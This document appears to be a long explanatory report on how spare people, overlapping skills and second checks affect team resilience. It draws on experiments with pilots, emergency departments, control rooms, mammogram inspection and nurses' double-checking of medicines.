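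Each team played ten rounds of a game against a computer. Every player had 20 troops, so the team had 160, and the players had under two minutes to divide them among three battlefields. The side with more troops on a battlefield won it, and the side that won more battlefields won the round. Before the game, the players ranked their teammates by how much they respected their judgement. During the game, they could send messages only to their top three choices and to anyone who had ranked them in the top three.

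After the fifth round, the researchers removed the player with the most links from 33 of the teams and left the other 19 intact. Players who had chosen the removed person could pick a new contact.

| | Intact teams, rounds 1–5 | Intact teams, rounds 6–10 | Depleted teams, rounds 1–5 | Depleted teams, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 14% | 35% | 21% | 41% |
| Messages per player per round | 6.5 | 7.9 | 6.2 | 6.9 |

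Both groups improved with practice, so the fair comparison is how much each improved. Messages per player rose in both, but by less in the teams that had lost someone. After adjusting for differences in the teams' networks, Edgerton and colleagues estimated this difference at about one message per player per round. Because the depleted teams also had one player fewer, their total stayed roughly level at just under 50 messages a round, while the intact teams' total grew from about 52 to 63.

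The loss also changed who talked to whom. Players who had been close to the missing person and found a new contact became more central to the team's conversation, while the others became more isolated. A manager who looked only at the busiest remaining members might think the team had made up for the loss and not notice that quieter members were now hearing less.

Losing the best-connected player cut a team's chance of winning a round by an estimated 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to show that the player did not matter. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of 19 points to a gain of 15, and a loss of 19 points would be serious for teams that were winning about 40 per cent of their rounds. Edgerton and colleagues calculate that a study would need around 7,000 teams to detect an effect of 2 points reliably.

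### Why a simple game can hide the loss

When a team lost a player and 20 troops, the computer also lost 20 troops, so the team's workload shrank along with the team. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect on communication, but few employers can reduce demand whenever someone leaves. The experiment therefore shows how losing a coordinator affects a team, but not what happens when the remaining members must also take on the lost member's work.

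Players also need very little coordination once their team has a good plan. The computer put about 60 per cent of its troops on one battlefield and about 40 per cent on another, chosen at random, and left the third almost empty. Suppose every player on a full team always places 9 troops on the first battlefield, 9 on the second and 2 on the third, which requires no messages. The team then has 72, 72 and 16 against roughly 96, 64 and 0 in some order, and it wins in four of the six orders. With seven players, the same rule gives 63, 63 and 14 against roughly 84, 56 and 0, and the team still wins in four of the six, so it can lose any member without harm.

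The teams won too few rounds to have been following a rule that good, but the fact that such a rule exists shows how little the game depends on any one person. Everyone could also see the result of every round, so the missing player took no private knowledge with them. Other teams can lose such knowledge, as when an accounts department loses the only person who knows why a supplier gets paid early.

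Edgerton and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy to show a loss. They cite an experiment by Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) in which individuals could outperform teams on simple tasks. If one person can do the work as well as eight, removing one of the eight should hardly matter. The finding therefore applies best to teams that follow a simple, shared routine, and is weak evidence about teams whose members hold different knowledge or must act at the same time.

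### Whether more links protect a team

A team in which everyone talks to everyone seems likely to cope better with losing a member than one that depends on a single coordinator, and some evidence supports this. Noozhawk, a Californian news site, describes work by Victor Amelkin and colleagues on four-person teams that spent an hour on a series of tasks. High-scoring teams tended to have networks in which most members were in direct contact and the others could still communicate if one member went silent.

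However, the researchers in that study measured how the teams happened to communicate and compared this with their scores, and nobody went silent. Teams may talk more because they are doing well, and Amelkin said the causal relationship still had to be worked out.

In an experiment, Argote, Aven and Kush (2018) assigned communication networks to small teams and varied member turnover. According to a summary by Edgerton and colleagues, decentralised teams did better when turnover was low, but centralised teams coordinated more efficiently when it was high. One plausible reason is that a newcomer to a centralised team can learn who knows what from one person, while a newcomer to a fully connected team has to build a relationship with everybody. Each departure also breaks more links in a fully connected team.

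A central coordinator helps a team absorb the loss of other people but leaves it vulnerable to losing the coordinator. Livas, Renshaw and Butts (2023), in *Calling The Dead*, examined that danger using models of communication in 17 groups that responded to the attack on the World Trade Center in 2001. They removed people from the simulated groups and let the rest reorganise. Losing well-connected people, or those with an official coordinating role, was especially damaging, and groups of specialist responders adapted more slowly. Survivors also waste scarce time trying to contact colleagues who can no longer answer, which is the problem the title refers to.

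Every simulated group adapted to some extent, and a few ended up better connected than if they had lost nobody. These results come from a model that the researchers fitted to records of real conversations. The model tracks who speaks to whom, so it cannot show whether a better-connected group would have rescued more people.

Earlier research on the same groups, which Livas and colleagues review, found that most of the people at the centre of the networks had no official coordinating role. An organisation chart may therefore not identify the person whose loss would harm the team most. An easy way to find out is to ask each member, as Edgerton and colleagues did, whose judgement they rely on. If one name comes up far more often than the others, the team needs someone who can take over that person's role. Having that replacement may be more useful than giving everybody more people to talk to.

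### What an extra person costs on ordinary days

Keeping an extra person on a team adds a salary and also leads to social loafing, in which people make less effort in a group than they would alone. In an early demonstration, the French engineer Max Ringelmann found that people pulling together exerted less force per head than people pulling alone, which psychologists call the Ringelmann effect. Later researchers concluded that part of the loss came from poor coordination and part from reduced effort.

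Most jobs, unlike pulling on a rope, involve discussion and ways to divide the work. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Watts, Mao and Suri studied a task closer to real work. They recruited 47 teams, ranging from one person to 32, to work online on crisis mapping, which means turning disaster reports into a map for relief workers.

People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, partly by choosing easier, less productive sub-tasks. But members of larger teams collaborated more, and the largest teams achieved more than the same number of people working separately, despite the lost effort. These teams performed about as well as experienced volunteers had in a real deployment.

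This weakens the claim that extra people always make a team worse. It does not justify any particular hire, because a team of 32 can outperform 32 people working separately even if the thirty-second member's output is worth less than their salary. Watts and colleagues also did not remove anyone from a working team or make anything fail, so their experiment measured the everyday drawbacks of a larger team but not how well extra people protect it against failure.

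Someone in an overstaffed team may save effort by spending all day on the easier jobs while the hard ones wait, and a manager cannot tell this from a timesheet. Making each person responsible for particular difficult tasks should reduce the problem, although the experiment did not test this.

### When one fewer person matters

The experiments disagree less than they first seem to, because they left the remaining people with different amounts of work.

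| Situation | Who was missing | Work left for the others | What happened | Spare or essential? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, normal flight | Second pilot | The same, with nothing failing | Lone pilots rated safety unacceptable | Spare for routine flying |
| NASA, both generators failed | Second pilot | Much more | No lone pilot found the best airport, and one ran off the runway | Essential for a good decision |
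| NASA, drive shaft failed | Second pilot | More | Fewer used the correct checklist, but all landed safely | Useful, but not essential for landing |
| Rutten and colleagues, medical emergency | Second pilot, resting | More | A wrong choice of airport stood until the pilot returned | Essential as a check |
| Edgerton and colleagues, troop game | Best-connected of eight players | Less, in proportion to the team | Less communication, with no clear effect on winning | Apparently spare for winning |
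| Livas and colleagues, simulated responders | Well-connected people and coordinators | Not measured | Communication suffered, then partly recovered | Essential at first |

Having one fewer person matters most when a failure adds work that several people must do at once. After the generators failed, the crew had to fly by hand, read the checklist and ask about the weather at the same time. A lone pilot had the skill to do each of these jobs and to land the aircraft, but could not do them all at once and dropped the search for better weather.

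A manager who proposes to cut a post can therefore ask whether the remaining staff will have to take on that person's work. A claims office that loses one of its five handlers and a fifth of its claims is like the teams in the troop game, and its performance may hardly change. If the claims stay, the office is closer to the cockpit, and the manager will find out how much it needed the fifth handler when a storm brings in a month's claims in a week.

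The experiments do not support a general rule about how large a team should be. They suggest that today's airliners need two pilots, mainly because no one has shown that anything else can do all of the second pilot's jobs. Even for airliners, the best figures come from groups of only six crews. A hospital or control room would need its own test, with its own staff and the kind of failure it most needs to survive.

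## How roles should overlap: experiments and field studies

When a claims office loses a handler, the others can take over that person's claims only if they know how to do the work. The manager has to decide in advance who should be able to do whose job. Teaching everyone every job is rarely practical, because each extra skill takes time to learn and maintain.

In the most useful experiment, researchers would give some teams overlapping roles and others separate ones, then remove a member or break some equipment, and compare how the teams coped. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment in 2025 or 2026, and earlier research covers only parts of the question.

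In *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023) had crews of a navigator, a photographer and a pilot fly simulated drones, and disrupted the missions with, for example, faults in the automation. How quickly a crew reorganised was correlated with how efficiently it photographed its targets. But every crew had the same three fixed jobs, so the results cannot show whether a navigator who could also work the camera would have helped.

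### Emergency teams with and without a bridging role

Researchers in a hospital, by contrast, could compare teams with more and less overlap, but they did not make anything fail. Aggarwal, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive versatility and adaptation to fluid participation in hospital emergency department teams*, used five months of 2011 records from a 12-bed emergency department on the west coast of the United States. Each team had one attending physician, who was in charge, and about seven nurses. Around half the teams also had a nurse practitioner.

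Nurse practitioners train first as nurses and can also do most of an attending physician's work under supervision, so their role overlaps with both the nurses' and the doctor's. Without a nurse practitioner, the doctor and the nurses could do few of each other's tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues call this a disconnected set of roles.

They divided each day into four blocks at the shift changes and treated the staff on duty in each block as a team. This gave 342 teams, led by seven physicians. They judged each team by how many patients it handed over to the next team and by how long its patients stayed compared with others who had the same diagnosis. Teams handed over 7.8 patients on average. Shorter stays are better, and so are fewer handovers, because details can get lost when new staff take over a case.

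| Teams without a nurse practitioner, compared with teams that had one | Patients handed over | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| All 342 teams, no adjustment | Fewer | No clear difference |
| All 342 teams, adjusted for workload, staffing and other differences | 3.2 more | Longer |
| 132 teams matched on patient load and number of nurses, with the same adjustments | 1.6 more, not statistically significant | Slightly longer, not statistically significant |

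The first two rows point in opposite directions because the hospital scheduled nurse practitioners for its busiest hours, typically from noon to 7 pm. Teams without one had fewer patients, and so fewer to hand over. Once Aggarwal and colleagues adjusted for this, the teams without a nurse practitioner had more handovers. The adjusted difference is large, about 40 per cent of the average number of handovers, but it depends on the adjustment being right. Busy shifts also had more nurses, and the two kinds of staffing were so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate.

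Matching the teams is a stricter test, but it discards more than 60 per cent of the data. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the matched result runs from about 0.3 fewer handovers to 3.6 more, which is compatible with both no effect and the full effect found in the larger sample.

Even a perfect match on those two measures would not account for team size. A team with seven nurses and a nurse practitioner has one more clinician than a team with seven nurses. Any benefit might come from the larger team, and a second doctor or an eighth nurse might have helped just as much. This matters to a manager deciding whether to hire someone or retrain a current employee. To separate the effect of the nurse practitioner's role from the effect of team size, a hospital would have to replace the nurse practitioner with another clinician.

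Physicians who scored about equally on thinking in pictures of objects, in spatial relationships and in words seemed to manage better without a nurse practitioner. In a team with disconnected roles, a physician whose scores were one standard deviation more even handed over about one and a half fewer patients per shift. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that such physicians find other solutions, such as changing which patients the team treats first. With only seven physicians, though, the result could reflect some other difference among them.

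The absences in this study were also planned. The hospital knew when it would have no nurse practitioner and expected those hours to be quieter. Aggarwal and colleagues leave the effect of sudden absences, such as sick leave, to future research.

### What it costs to help a colleague

Overlap protects a team only when somebody uses it. Psychologists call this backing-up behaviour, which means choosing to give a teammate effort or resources so that the teammate can do their own job. It involves several steps, and each can go wrong:

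1. Someone notices that a colleague is overloaded, or the colleague asks for help.
2. The potential helper judges whether the need is real, by comparing the colleague's workload with the resources they have.
3. The two agree on who will do what, which takes time and attention from both.
4. The helper does part of the colleague's work, and the helper's own work waits.

Early research concentrated on the benefit of helping teammates. Porter and colleagues (2003) found that when one member of a team had a heavy workload, the team performed better if the others gave more help. In *Harmful Help*, Barnes, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2008) set out to measure the drawbacks as well.

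In one experiment, 272 management students played a half-hour computer simulation in 68 teams of four. Each player guarded a quarter of a map against enemy forces but could go into a teammate's quarter to help. Every team faced 144 moving targets, some of them friendly. In some teams, each quarter received 36 targets. In the others, one quarter received 72 and the other three received 24 each.

Barnes and colleagues found that when the work was evenly spread, players who gave more help left more enemies untouched in their own areas. They detected no such neglect when one player had half the work and the helpers had less of their own to do.

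The evidence that helping leads people to neglect their own work therefore comes from about 30 teams with even workloads. Across all 68 teams, those that helped more neglected less work, probably because most of the helping took place in teams with uneven workloads, where helpers had time to spare. Barnes and colleagues present this correlation as evidence that helping generally increases neglect, although it is in the opposite direction.

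Teams with uneven workloads helped each other far more but still scored much worse. The researchers assigned the workloads at random, which makes this stronger evidence than any comparison based on how much help players chose to give. In this task, dividing the work evenly at the start was better than relying on colleagues to help whoever had too much. An office can often do the same by redistributing cases each morning, before anyone falls behind.

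The same teams then had ten minutes to plan and played again. Players who had received a lot of help in the first session dealt with fewer enemies themselves in the second, even after adjustment for how many they had dealt with before. This happened mainly in teams where a teammate could see the recipient's workload without going to look for it. Barnes and colleagues interpret this as dependence and social loafing. They think people can get help more easily, and so rely on it, when a teammate can confirm that they are busy.

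A less discouraging explanation is that teammates who could see the enemies in the recipient's area also dealt with some of them, which left fewer for the recipient. The analysis cannot rule this out because it did not adjust for how much help each player received in the second session. The researchers also did not assign help at random.

Both explanations support tracking who gets help and how often. If the same person needs help every week, they may have too much work or too little training. Routine help hides the problem and uses up time that colleagues would need in a real emergency.

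### Why partial overlap can beat exact duplication

A team can provide cover with two people who have identical skills, or with people whose skills partly overlap. Biologists and engineers call the second arrangement degeneracy. Dey and Marchetti (2025), in *Notes on Degeneracy and Robustness*, define it as the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, and reserve "redundancy" for identical backups. Landau's airliner, whose other controls made up for a faulty rudder, was degenerate in this sense.

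Partial overlap makes a shared weakness less likely and can also make spare time useful in more places. For example, a claims office might have three handlers and receive motor, home and travel claims. Each handler can finish one batch a day, and an ordinary day brings one batch of each kind. Ana can handle motor and home claims, and Cara can handle travel and motor claims. Ben can handle home claims and has time to learn one more kind.

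If Ben learns motor claims, his skills will exactly match Ana's. If he learns travel claims, his skills will partly overlap with both Ana's and Cara's. The office pays for six skills in total either way.

| What happens | Ben learns motor claims | Ben learns travel claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | All done | All done |
| Two batches of travel, one of home | One travel batch waits | All done |
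| Two batches of travel, one of motor | One travel batch waits | All done |
| Two batches of home, one of motor | All done | All done |
| Three batches of motor | All done | One motor batch waits |
| Cara is away on an ordinary day | Travel claims have to wait | The office can choose which kind waits |

Suppose an airline strike brings in two batches of travel claims on a day with one batch of home claims and no motor claims. Ana is free but cannot handle travel claims. If Ben has learned them, Ana can help indirectly by taking over the home claims so that Ben can join Cara on travel. If Ben has learned motor claims instead, Ana sits idle while a travel batch waits.

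The best second skill for Ben depends on which surges are likely. One kind of claim can double while another disappears in six ways. The office can handle all six if Ben learns travel claims, but only four if he learns motor claims. Duplicating the motor skill is still better if the office is mainly worried about a day with only motor claims, because all three handlers could then work on them.

Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Networked buffering*, used a computer model of genes and proteins to study the same effect on a larger scale. Each protein could do two jobs. In some simulated systems, proteins came in groups with identical abilities, while in others each protein shared only one of its jobs with any neighbour. Both kinds of system had the same total abilities.

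Systems with partial overlap coped better when the environment changed, and their advantage grew with the size of the change. They could also lose more combinations of genes and still work, especially when the system was large. Whitacre and Bender then let only the proteins that shared a job with the disabled ones respond. This blocked help from passing along a chain, as it does from Ana to Ben to the travel claims, and the advantage of partial overlap disappeared. This indirect help had provided about half of those systems' ability to withstand lost genes.

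That figure of one half does not apply to human teams, because proteins in the model switch functions without a handover, a briefing or a mistake on the first attempt. The model also puts few limits on which two functions a protein can combine, whereas a hospital cannot have a porter and an anaesthetist cover for each other.

Long chains are also awkward for people. Suppose ten people form a ring, and each can do their own job and the next person's. They need only 20 skills between them, compared with 100 if everyone learned everything. But if one person's work stops and another's doubles, as many as nine people may have to change jobs. Someone must also notice the spare time at one end of the chain and work out who should move where. Teaching a few people a third skill could reduce the number of moves.

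### Finding the gaps in a team's skills

A manager can apply this with a grid that lists people down the side and tasks across the top. Dey and Marchetti use a similar method, recording a 1 where an element can perform a function "with acceptable quality" and a 0 where it cannot. For a team, a mark should mean that the person could do the task acceptably well tomorrow. Someone who last did it five years ago may not be able to.

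A task with only one mark depends on one person. If the grid splits into groups that share no tasks, people with spare time in one group can't help the others. The most useful training often adds a second person to a one-person task or connects two separate groups, even if it seems less natural than teaching someone a job close to their own. In the claims office, Ben might find motor claims easier to learn than travel claims, but if he learned motor, Cara would still be the only person who could handle travel.

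The grid is worth making because summary figures can hide a gap. Kiss (2026), in *Role of Diversity in Team Performance*, shows this with a simulation in which ten artificial managers complete seven tasks, each involving nine skills. Kiss built two teams that matched on the standard measures, which are the breadth of the average member's skills and the variety of the members' strongest skills, but one team was very weak in five of the nine skills. Kiss calls this "missing expertise", meaning that the team as a whole lacks a skill. The simulation did not remove any managers partway through.

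Kiss also compared specialists, who had all their ability in one skill, with generalists, who had the same total ability spread over all nine. Generalists were slower at each skill but could always make progress. A specialist who got stuck could pass the task only to a colleague with similar enough skills. Mixed teams usually finished everything when generalists counted as similar enough to receive these tasks. When the similarity rule was too strict for that, specialists stayed stuck even if generalists on their team could have finished the work.

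Kiss partly built the benefit of similar skills into this result by making similarity a condition for passing on a task. Real specialists can explain a problem to someone from another field, though it may take longer. The simulation is better evidence for checking the whole team's coverage than for any particular mix of specialists and generalists.

### Learning each other's jobs, or practising when things go wrong

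Cross-training is the usual way to fill the gaps in the grid. It can mean anything from hearing a colleague describe their work to doing it for a month. Only training near the upper end of this range prepares someone to take over, but a short briefing may still help people notice when a colleague is in trouble and know what to send them.

*Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared cross-training with perturbation training, in which researchers deliberately disrupt how team members interact while they are still learning the task. The team has to find new ways to coordinate instead of settling into one routine. According to the ASU News story *Article on training adaptive teams earns professors, postdoc national recognition*, the researchers divided 26 teams among these two methods and more traditional procedural training. Each team flew nine simulated drone missions,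 three of which tested how well it adapted to new situations.

The teams that had trained under disruption did significantly better on two of the three tests. The teams they beat included those trained on each other's roles, according to *Better Teamwork Comes From Facing Challenges*, a summary of Gorman's work by the Association for Psychological Science. Cooke found this somewhat surprising, because cross-training is so common that many people assume it is the best way to make a team adaptable.

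The experiment split 26 teams among three methods, about nine per method, so it could reliably detect only large differences. It also measured how teams handled unfamiliar situations, not how they covered for a missing colleague. A team that is good at improvising still cannot process payroll if nobody left in the office knows how. Gorman and colleagues do credit cross-training with some benefit for adaptability.

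The two methods therefore suit different failures. If the main worry is absence, people need to learn specific tasks from the grid. If it is an unfamiliar problem that several people must solve, they need practice at working together when the usual arrangements fail. An office can combine the two by choosing a quiet day, telling one person not to answer questions, and having the others do that person's work. This would also show which marks in the grid are out of date. None of these experiments tested the combination, but the exercise takes little effort and the manager can stop it at any time.

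### Keeping overlap alive

Skills fade, so a team has to keep using them. The aircraft carrier crews that Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts studied did this by changing jobs often and practicing constantly. The navy set aside training time for this, and much of a carrier's peacetime activity was training anyway. An office that expects people to learn each other's jobs without reducing their ordinary work doesn't give them that time.

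Rotation also gives people less time with the same colleagues, and studies differ on whether this is harmful. Using Premier League football data, Pasarakonda, Maynard and colleagues (2025) found in *How Team Familiarity Mitigates Negative Consequences of Team Composition Disruptions* that familiarity reduced the harm when a team lost or changed a player during a match. In the emergency department, teams whose members had worked together more often in the previous 28 days also handed over fewer patients, even after adjustment for workload.

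In *Team coordination dynamics* (2010), however, mixed teams without a long history together adapted better to disruptions than teams that had stayed together. The results may differ because the studies tested different things. Familiar colleagues know what to expect of each other when someone drops out, while people who have worked with many partners may be less attached to one way of doing the task. A manager could rotate people within a stable group of perhaps fifteen, so they learn new jobs and still work with colleagues they know.

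Research described by NTU Singapore (2026) found that teams whose members belonged to many other teams performed better but were less adaptable. Busy people saved time by sticking to responsibilities they already knew, so they gained less of the varied experience that helps people recognise when an approach has stopped working. Teams whose members had varied expertise gained more from these multiple memberships, because they were more likely to share and debate what they had learned on outside projects.

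A count of backups should also allow for the limits on each person's time. An accountant who belongs to four teams can be listed as cover in four different grids. If the end of the tax year makes all four teams busy at once, at least three of them will find that their backup is already working for another team.

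## Why second checks fail and how to make them work

A person acting as backup may not check carefully, even with time to spare. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin measured this in a simulated control room, where people watched an automated chemical plant and stepped in when the automation was wrong.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people order chemicals, change coolant and check an automated system, all at the same time. The system reported on a reaction chamber about every 20 seconds. To verify a report, a person had to open two readings, such as temperature and pressure. Some participants did all three jobs alone. Others shared the checking with a partner behind a partition and knew that only the team's result would count.

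People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 reports on average, or 78 per cent. People with a partner checked 85, or 59 per cent. Together, two partners covered 125 reports. Two people choosing reports independently and checking at the solo rate would have covered about 137. The gain from 112 to 125 was not statistically significant, but with only about nine pairs the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Both groups reported about the same motivation, so a manager would not have discovered the problem by asking people how motivated they were.

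The automation in that experiment never failed, but Dietlind Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) also measured how many failures people found. People who shared the monitoring and expected no individual feedback found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. Cymek told people in other pairs to expect feedback on their individual performance after the session. They monitored about as well as people working alone, and as a pair they found more failures.

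Suppose one person working alone finds 80 per cent of failures. Two such people checking independently would find 96 per cent (1 − 0.2²). If sharing the job makes each of them find 25 per cent fewer, each finds 60 per cent and the pair finds 84 per cent (1 − 0.4²). The second person then adds 4 percentage points instead of 16. If the two also tend to overlook the same things, so that one misses half of what the other missed, the pair finds 80 per cent (1 − 0.4 × 0.5), the same as one person working alone.

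### Whether to show the second checker the first result

The control-room partners worked at the same time. In offices and hospitals, one person often checks after another, so someone has to decide whether the second checker sees the first one's conclusion.

Cymek and Manzey tested both arrangements in 2022, again with quality control as one of three jobs. Neither person loafed when they couldn't see each other's verdicts. A second person who could see the verdicts of a highly reliable partner checked much less and found fewer defects, and didn't put the saved effort into the job that was theirs alone. Pairs still found more defects than individuals in both arrangements.

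*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) repeated the comparison without the competing jobs. Participants searched 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E, which stood for a tumour, and had to ignore the similar letter F. Each image was blurred except where the participant moved the mouse, so Cymek could record how much of it they searched. A tenth of the images contained an E. A coloured frame warned participants when they were taking too long.

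Second inspectors saw nothing of the earlier search in the blind experiment, but in the non-blind one they saw marks that seemed to come from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct on the first 240 images and absent from the last 80, as if a good colleague had become tired. The non-blind detection figures below cover only those last 80 images.

| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
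|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Blind* | | | | |
| Share of image searched | 89% | 89% | 87% | 98% |
| Targets found | 40% | 50% | 46% | 71% |
| *Non-blind* | | | | |
| Share of image searched | 89% | 91% | 87% | 98% |
| Targets found | 36% | 44% | 34% | 67% |

Pairs clearly beat individuals in both experiments. The blind pairs did almost as well as they would have if their misses were unconnected, in which case two people who find 50 and 46 per cent alone would find 73 per cent between them. In the non-blind experiment, second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also raised far fewer false alarms.

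This result is more favourable to non-blind checks than the 2022 result, perhaps because participants had no other work to do at the same time. But the scripted marks were never wrong, so the experiment could not show whether a second inspector would accept a colleague's false alarm. The pairs also never worked together, because they were formed afterwards by combining individual results. Cymek cites a Dutch comparison on real mammograms in which blind double reading found slightly more cancers than non-blind reading, with slightly more false alarms.

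A partner's reputation matters less than their visible record. In *Redundant systems influences on performance* (Conte and Jacobs, 1997), people checked documents that someone else had already reviewed. According to Cymek's summary, they spent less time and missed more errors when the earlier reviewer was highly reliable, but not when the reviewer was less reliable. In another experiment that Cymek describes, people inspected images of a copper component after a partner who had found only 66 per cent of the flaws. Telling them the partner was highly experienced did not change how many flaws they found, probably because they could see what the partner had missed.

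A non-blind check is weakest when the first checker is nearly always right, because the second person finds nothing for months and comes to believe that looking is a waste of time.

### Double checks on hospital wards

Hospitals have long asked two nurses to check high-risk medicines. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. For most medicines, the hospital required the second nurse to check independently, and its written policy told the nurses not to give each other details that might influence the result.

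The policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked nearly all of them, but only 36 (1 per cent) were checked independently. Another 93 per cent got what researchers call a primed check, in which one nurse told the other something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug.

Doses given with a double check had about 72 errors per 100, compared with 71 per 100 without one. These counts include any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, so they do not measure harm. Only 231 doses lacked a complete check, so the comparison is imprecise. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of an error with a double check could have been from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher than without one.

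Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which the policy made it optional. These doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for optional doses that only one nurse checked, and the difference remained after adjustment. Almost all of these double-checks were primed too, so independence cannot explain the lower error rate. Nurses may be good at recognising when they need help, or those who asked for a check may already have been more careful.

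A review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found too little evidence to say whether double checks reduce errors or harm. Only one of the three good-quality studies linked double checks to fewer errors. None of the 13 measured harm, and only three reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones.

The best test so far of an independent check is a randomised trial from March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs, giving simulated doses containing planted errors. Each pair used both single checking and independent double checking.

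| Errors found | Single check | Independent double check |
|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66% | 78% |
| Five or more years' experience | 63% | 83% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73% | 67%, no clear difference |

Two independent nurses who each found 66 per cent of errors would find 89 per cent together, so the double check achieved about half of its theoretical gain. Less experienced nurses found 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers, which suggests that they relied on the second checker. The nurses were probably more alert than usual, because they knew they were in a simulation and met far more errors than they would on an ordinary shift.

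On a real ward, a signature for a double check doesn't show that anyone did the check. In the hospital simulation *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. The most common item was the dose, which 48 per cent checked.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of why nurses skip checks or do them badly. The reasons included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, having no second nurse nearby, and believing that a check was unnecessary. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode audits increased the number of checks in some hospitals, but many studies counted a check as done if someone had documented it, so a hospital could record full compliance without catching any more errors.

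### Testing Sagan's objections

Sagan wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* in response to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001. His three objections to adding guards were common-cause failure, shirking and greater risk-taking.

Common-cause failure is the best-supported reason second checks fail. In NASA's simulator, a second pilot did not help crews keep cabin pressure, because both pilots had the same gap in their knowledge. Sagan worried that each new guard might be working for the attackers. Bunn replied that one traitor is a serious threat among five guards but may make little difference among 20, and that a larger force can put two people on every critical job. Adding guards therefore increases the risk from traitors only if one traitor can defeat all the other guards.

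Evidence for shirking depends on how people share the work. Sagan illustrated shirking with a guard who is 75 per cent effective alone, and assumed that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then 84 per cent effective together, three are 83 per cent effective, and six are completely ineffective. Bunn showed that this result depends heavily on the assumption. If each additional guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, combined effectiveness peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and then declines slowly.

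People in the control room cut their checking by 19 points when they had one partner, which is more than Sagan assumed. In the blind inspections, people did not cut their checking at all. None of these experiments added a third checker, so they do not show which curve is right for larger groups.

Ghaffarzadegan's simulation suggested that shirking wastes guards but does not by itself make a site less secure in the long run. That result follows partly from the assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55 per cent, so enough extra guards will always make up for the shirking.

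The checking experiments provide little evidence about risk-taking, because participants could not choose a more dangerous job. In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, managers who felt secure opened more risky sites until they had no spare protection left. This alone did not reduce security, but it made the system easier to defeat. An office can watch for a similar effect by recording whether batches get larger or deadlines get shorter after it adds a check.

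The designer Don Norman suggested a fourth problem in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). Dedicated workers get round any safety measure that stops them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door. This explanation fits the Sydney wards better than shirking does. The nurses there found a colleague and spent an average of over six minutes on each check, but they dropped the awkward requirement not to talk about the medicine.

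Norman also mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspected that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, but one crash cannot show this, because a smaller group might have missed it too.

### Choosing what to check twice

Double-checking in the 2026 trial took about five extra minutes for each set of medicines and caught about 11 more of every 100 errors. If one set in 50 contained a serious error, nurses would have to double-check about 440 sets, or work for 36 hours, to catch one more. If one set in ten did, catching one more would take about seven hours. A hospital that double-checks everything spends most of that time on medicines that were already correct.

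ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* supports double checks when they are used selectively and done correctly, and Zhao and colleagues also want hospitals to require them only in higher-risk situations. One children's intensive care unit went further and replaced double checks on high-risk medicines with single ones. According to Patient Safety Solutions, reported medication events did not change, and the share of nurses who favoured single checks rose from 59 to 94 per cent. However, staff can report only the errors they notice, and they may notice fewer without a second nurse checking.

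Dropping low-value checks also makes the remaining ones easier to do properly. A nurse may be able to find a quiet place for two independent checks a shift, but not for 20.

### Designing the check

Five choices follow from this evidence. Each has a cost, and each can stop working without anyone noticing.

| Choice | Main cost | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Blind the check | The second person repeats the whole job, and the pair raises more false alarms | The two checkers almost never disagree |
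| Give individual feedback | Someone has to score each person's work | People flag everything to protect their scores |
| Vary the method or information | The team has two procedures to teach and maintain | Both checkers still miss the same faults |
| Plant known faults | Someone has to make them, track them and remove them | Checkers find the planted faults, but customers or patients still find real ones |
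| Name who acts on disagreement | Work stops while that person decides | The senior person always wins, or nobody records disagreements |

Blinding a check can be as simple as having the second person write down an answer before seeing the first person's. In Cymek's blind experiment, false alarms nearly doubled, from 1.6 per 320 images for individuals to 3 for pairs. That increase is worth accepting if a miss could kill someone, but may not be if a false alarm does as much damage as a miss.

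A blind check also lets a manager estimate how many errors both people missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one checker finds 40 real errors, the other finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The second checker found 28 of the first one's 40, or 70 per cent. If the second checker also found 70 per cent of all the errors, there are 50 in total. Together they found 47, so about three remain. The true number remaining is probably higher, because some errors are hard for everybody to see.

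Individual feedback worked in the control room even though it came only after the session, because people expected it. Employees who never receive the feedback they were promised will soon stop expecting it. Scores should count false alarms as well as misses, because otherwise the safest strategy is to flag everything.

To vary the method, one nurse could read the dose from the chart while the other recalculates it from the patient's weight. The manager has to make sure the second method is good enough to catch errors, because an unreliable method is a poor check even if it fails in different ways from the first.

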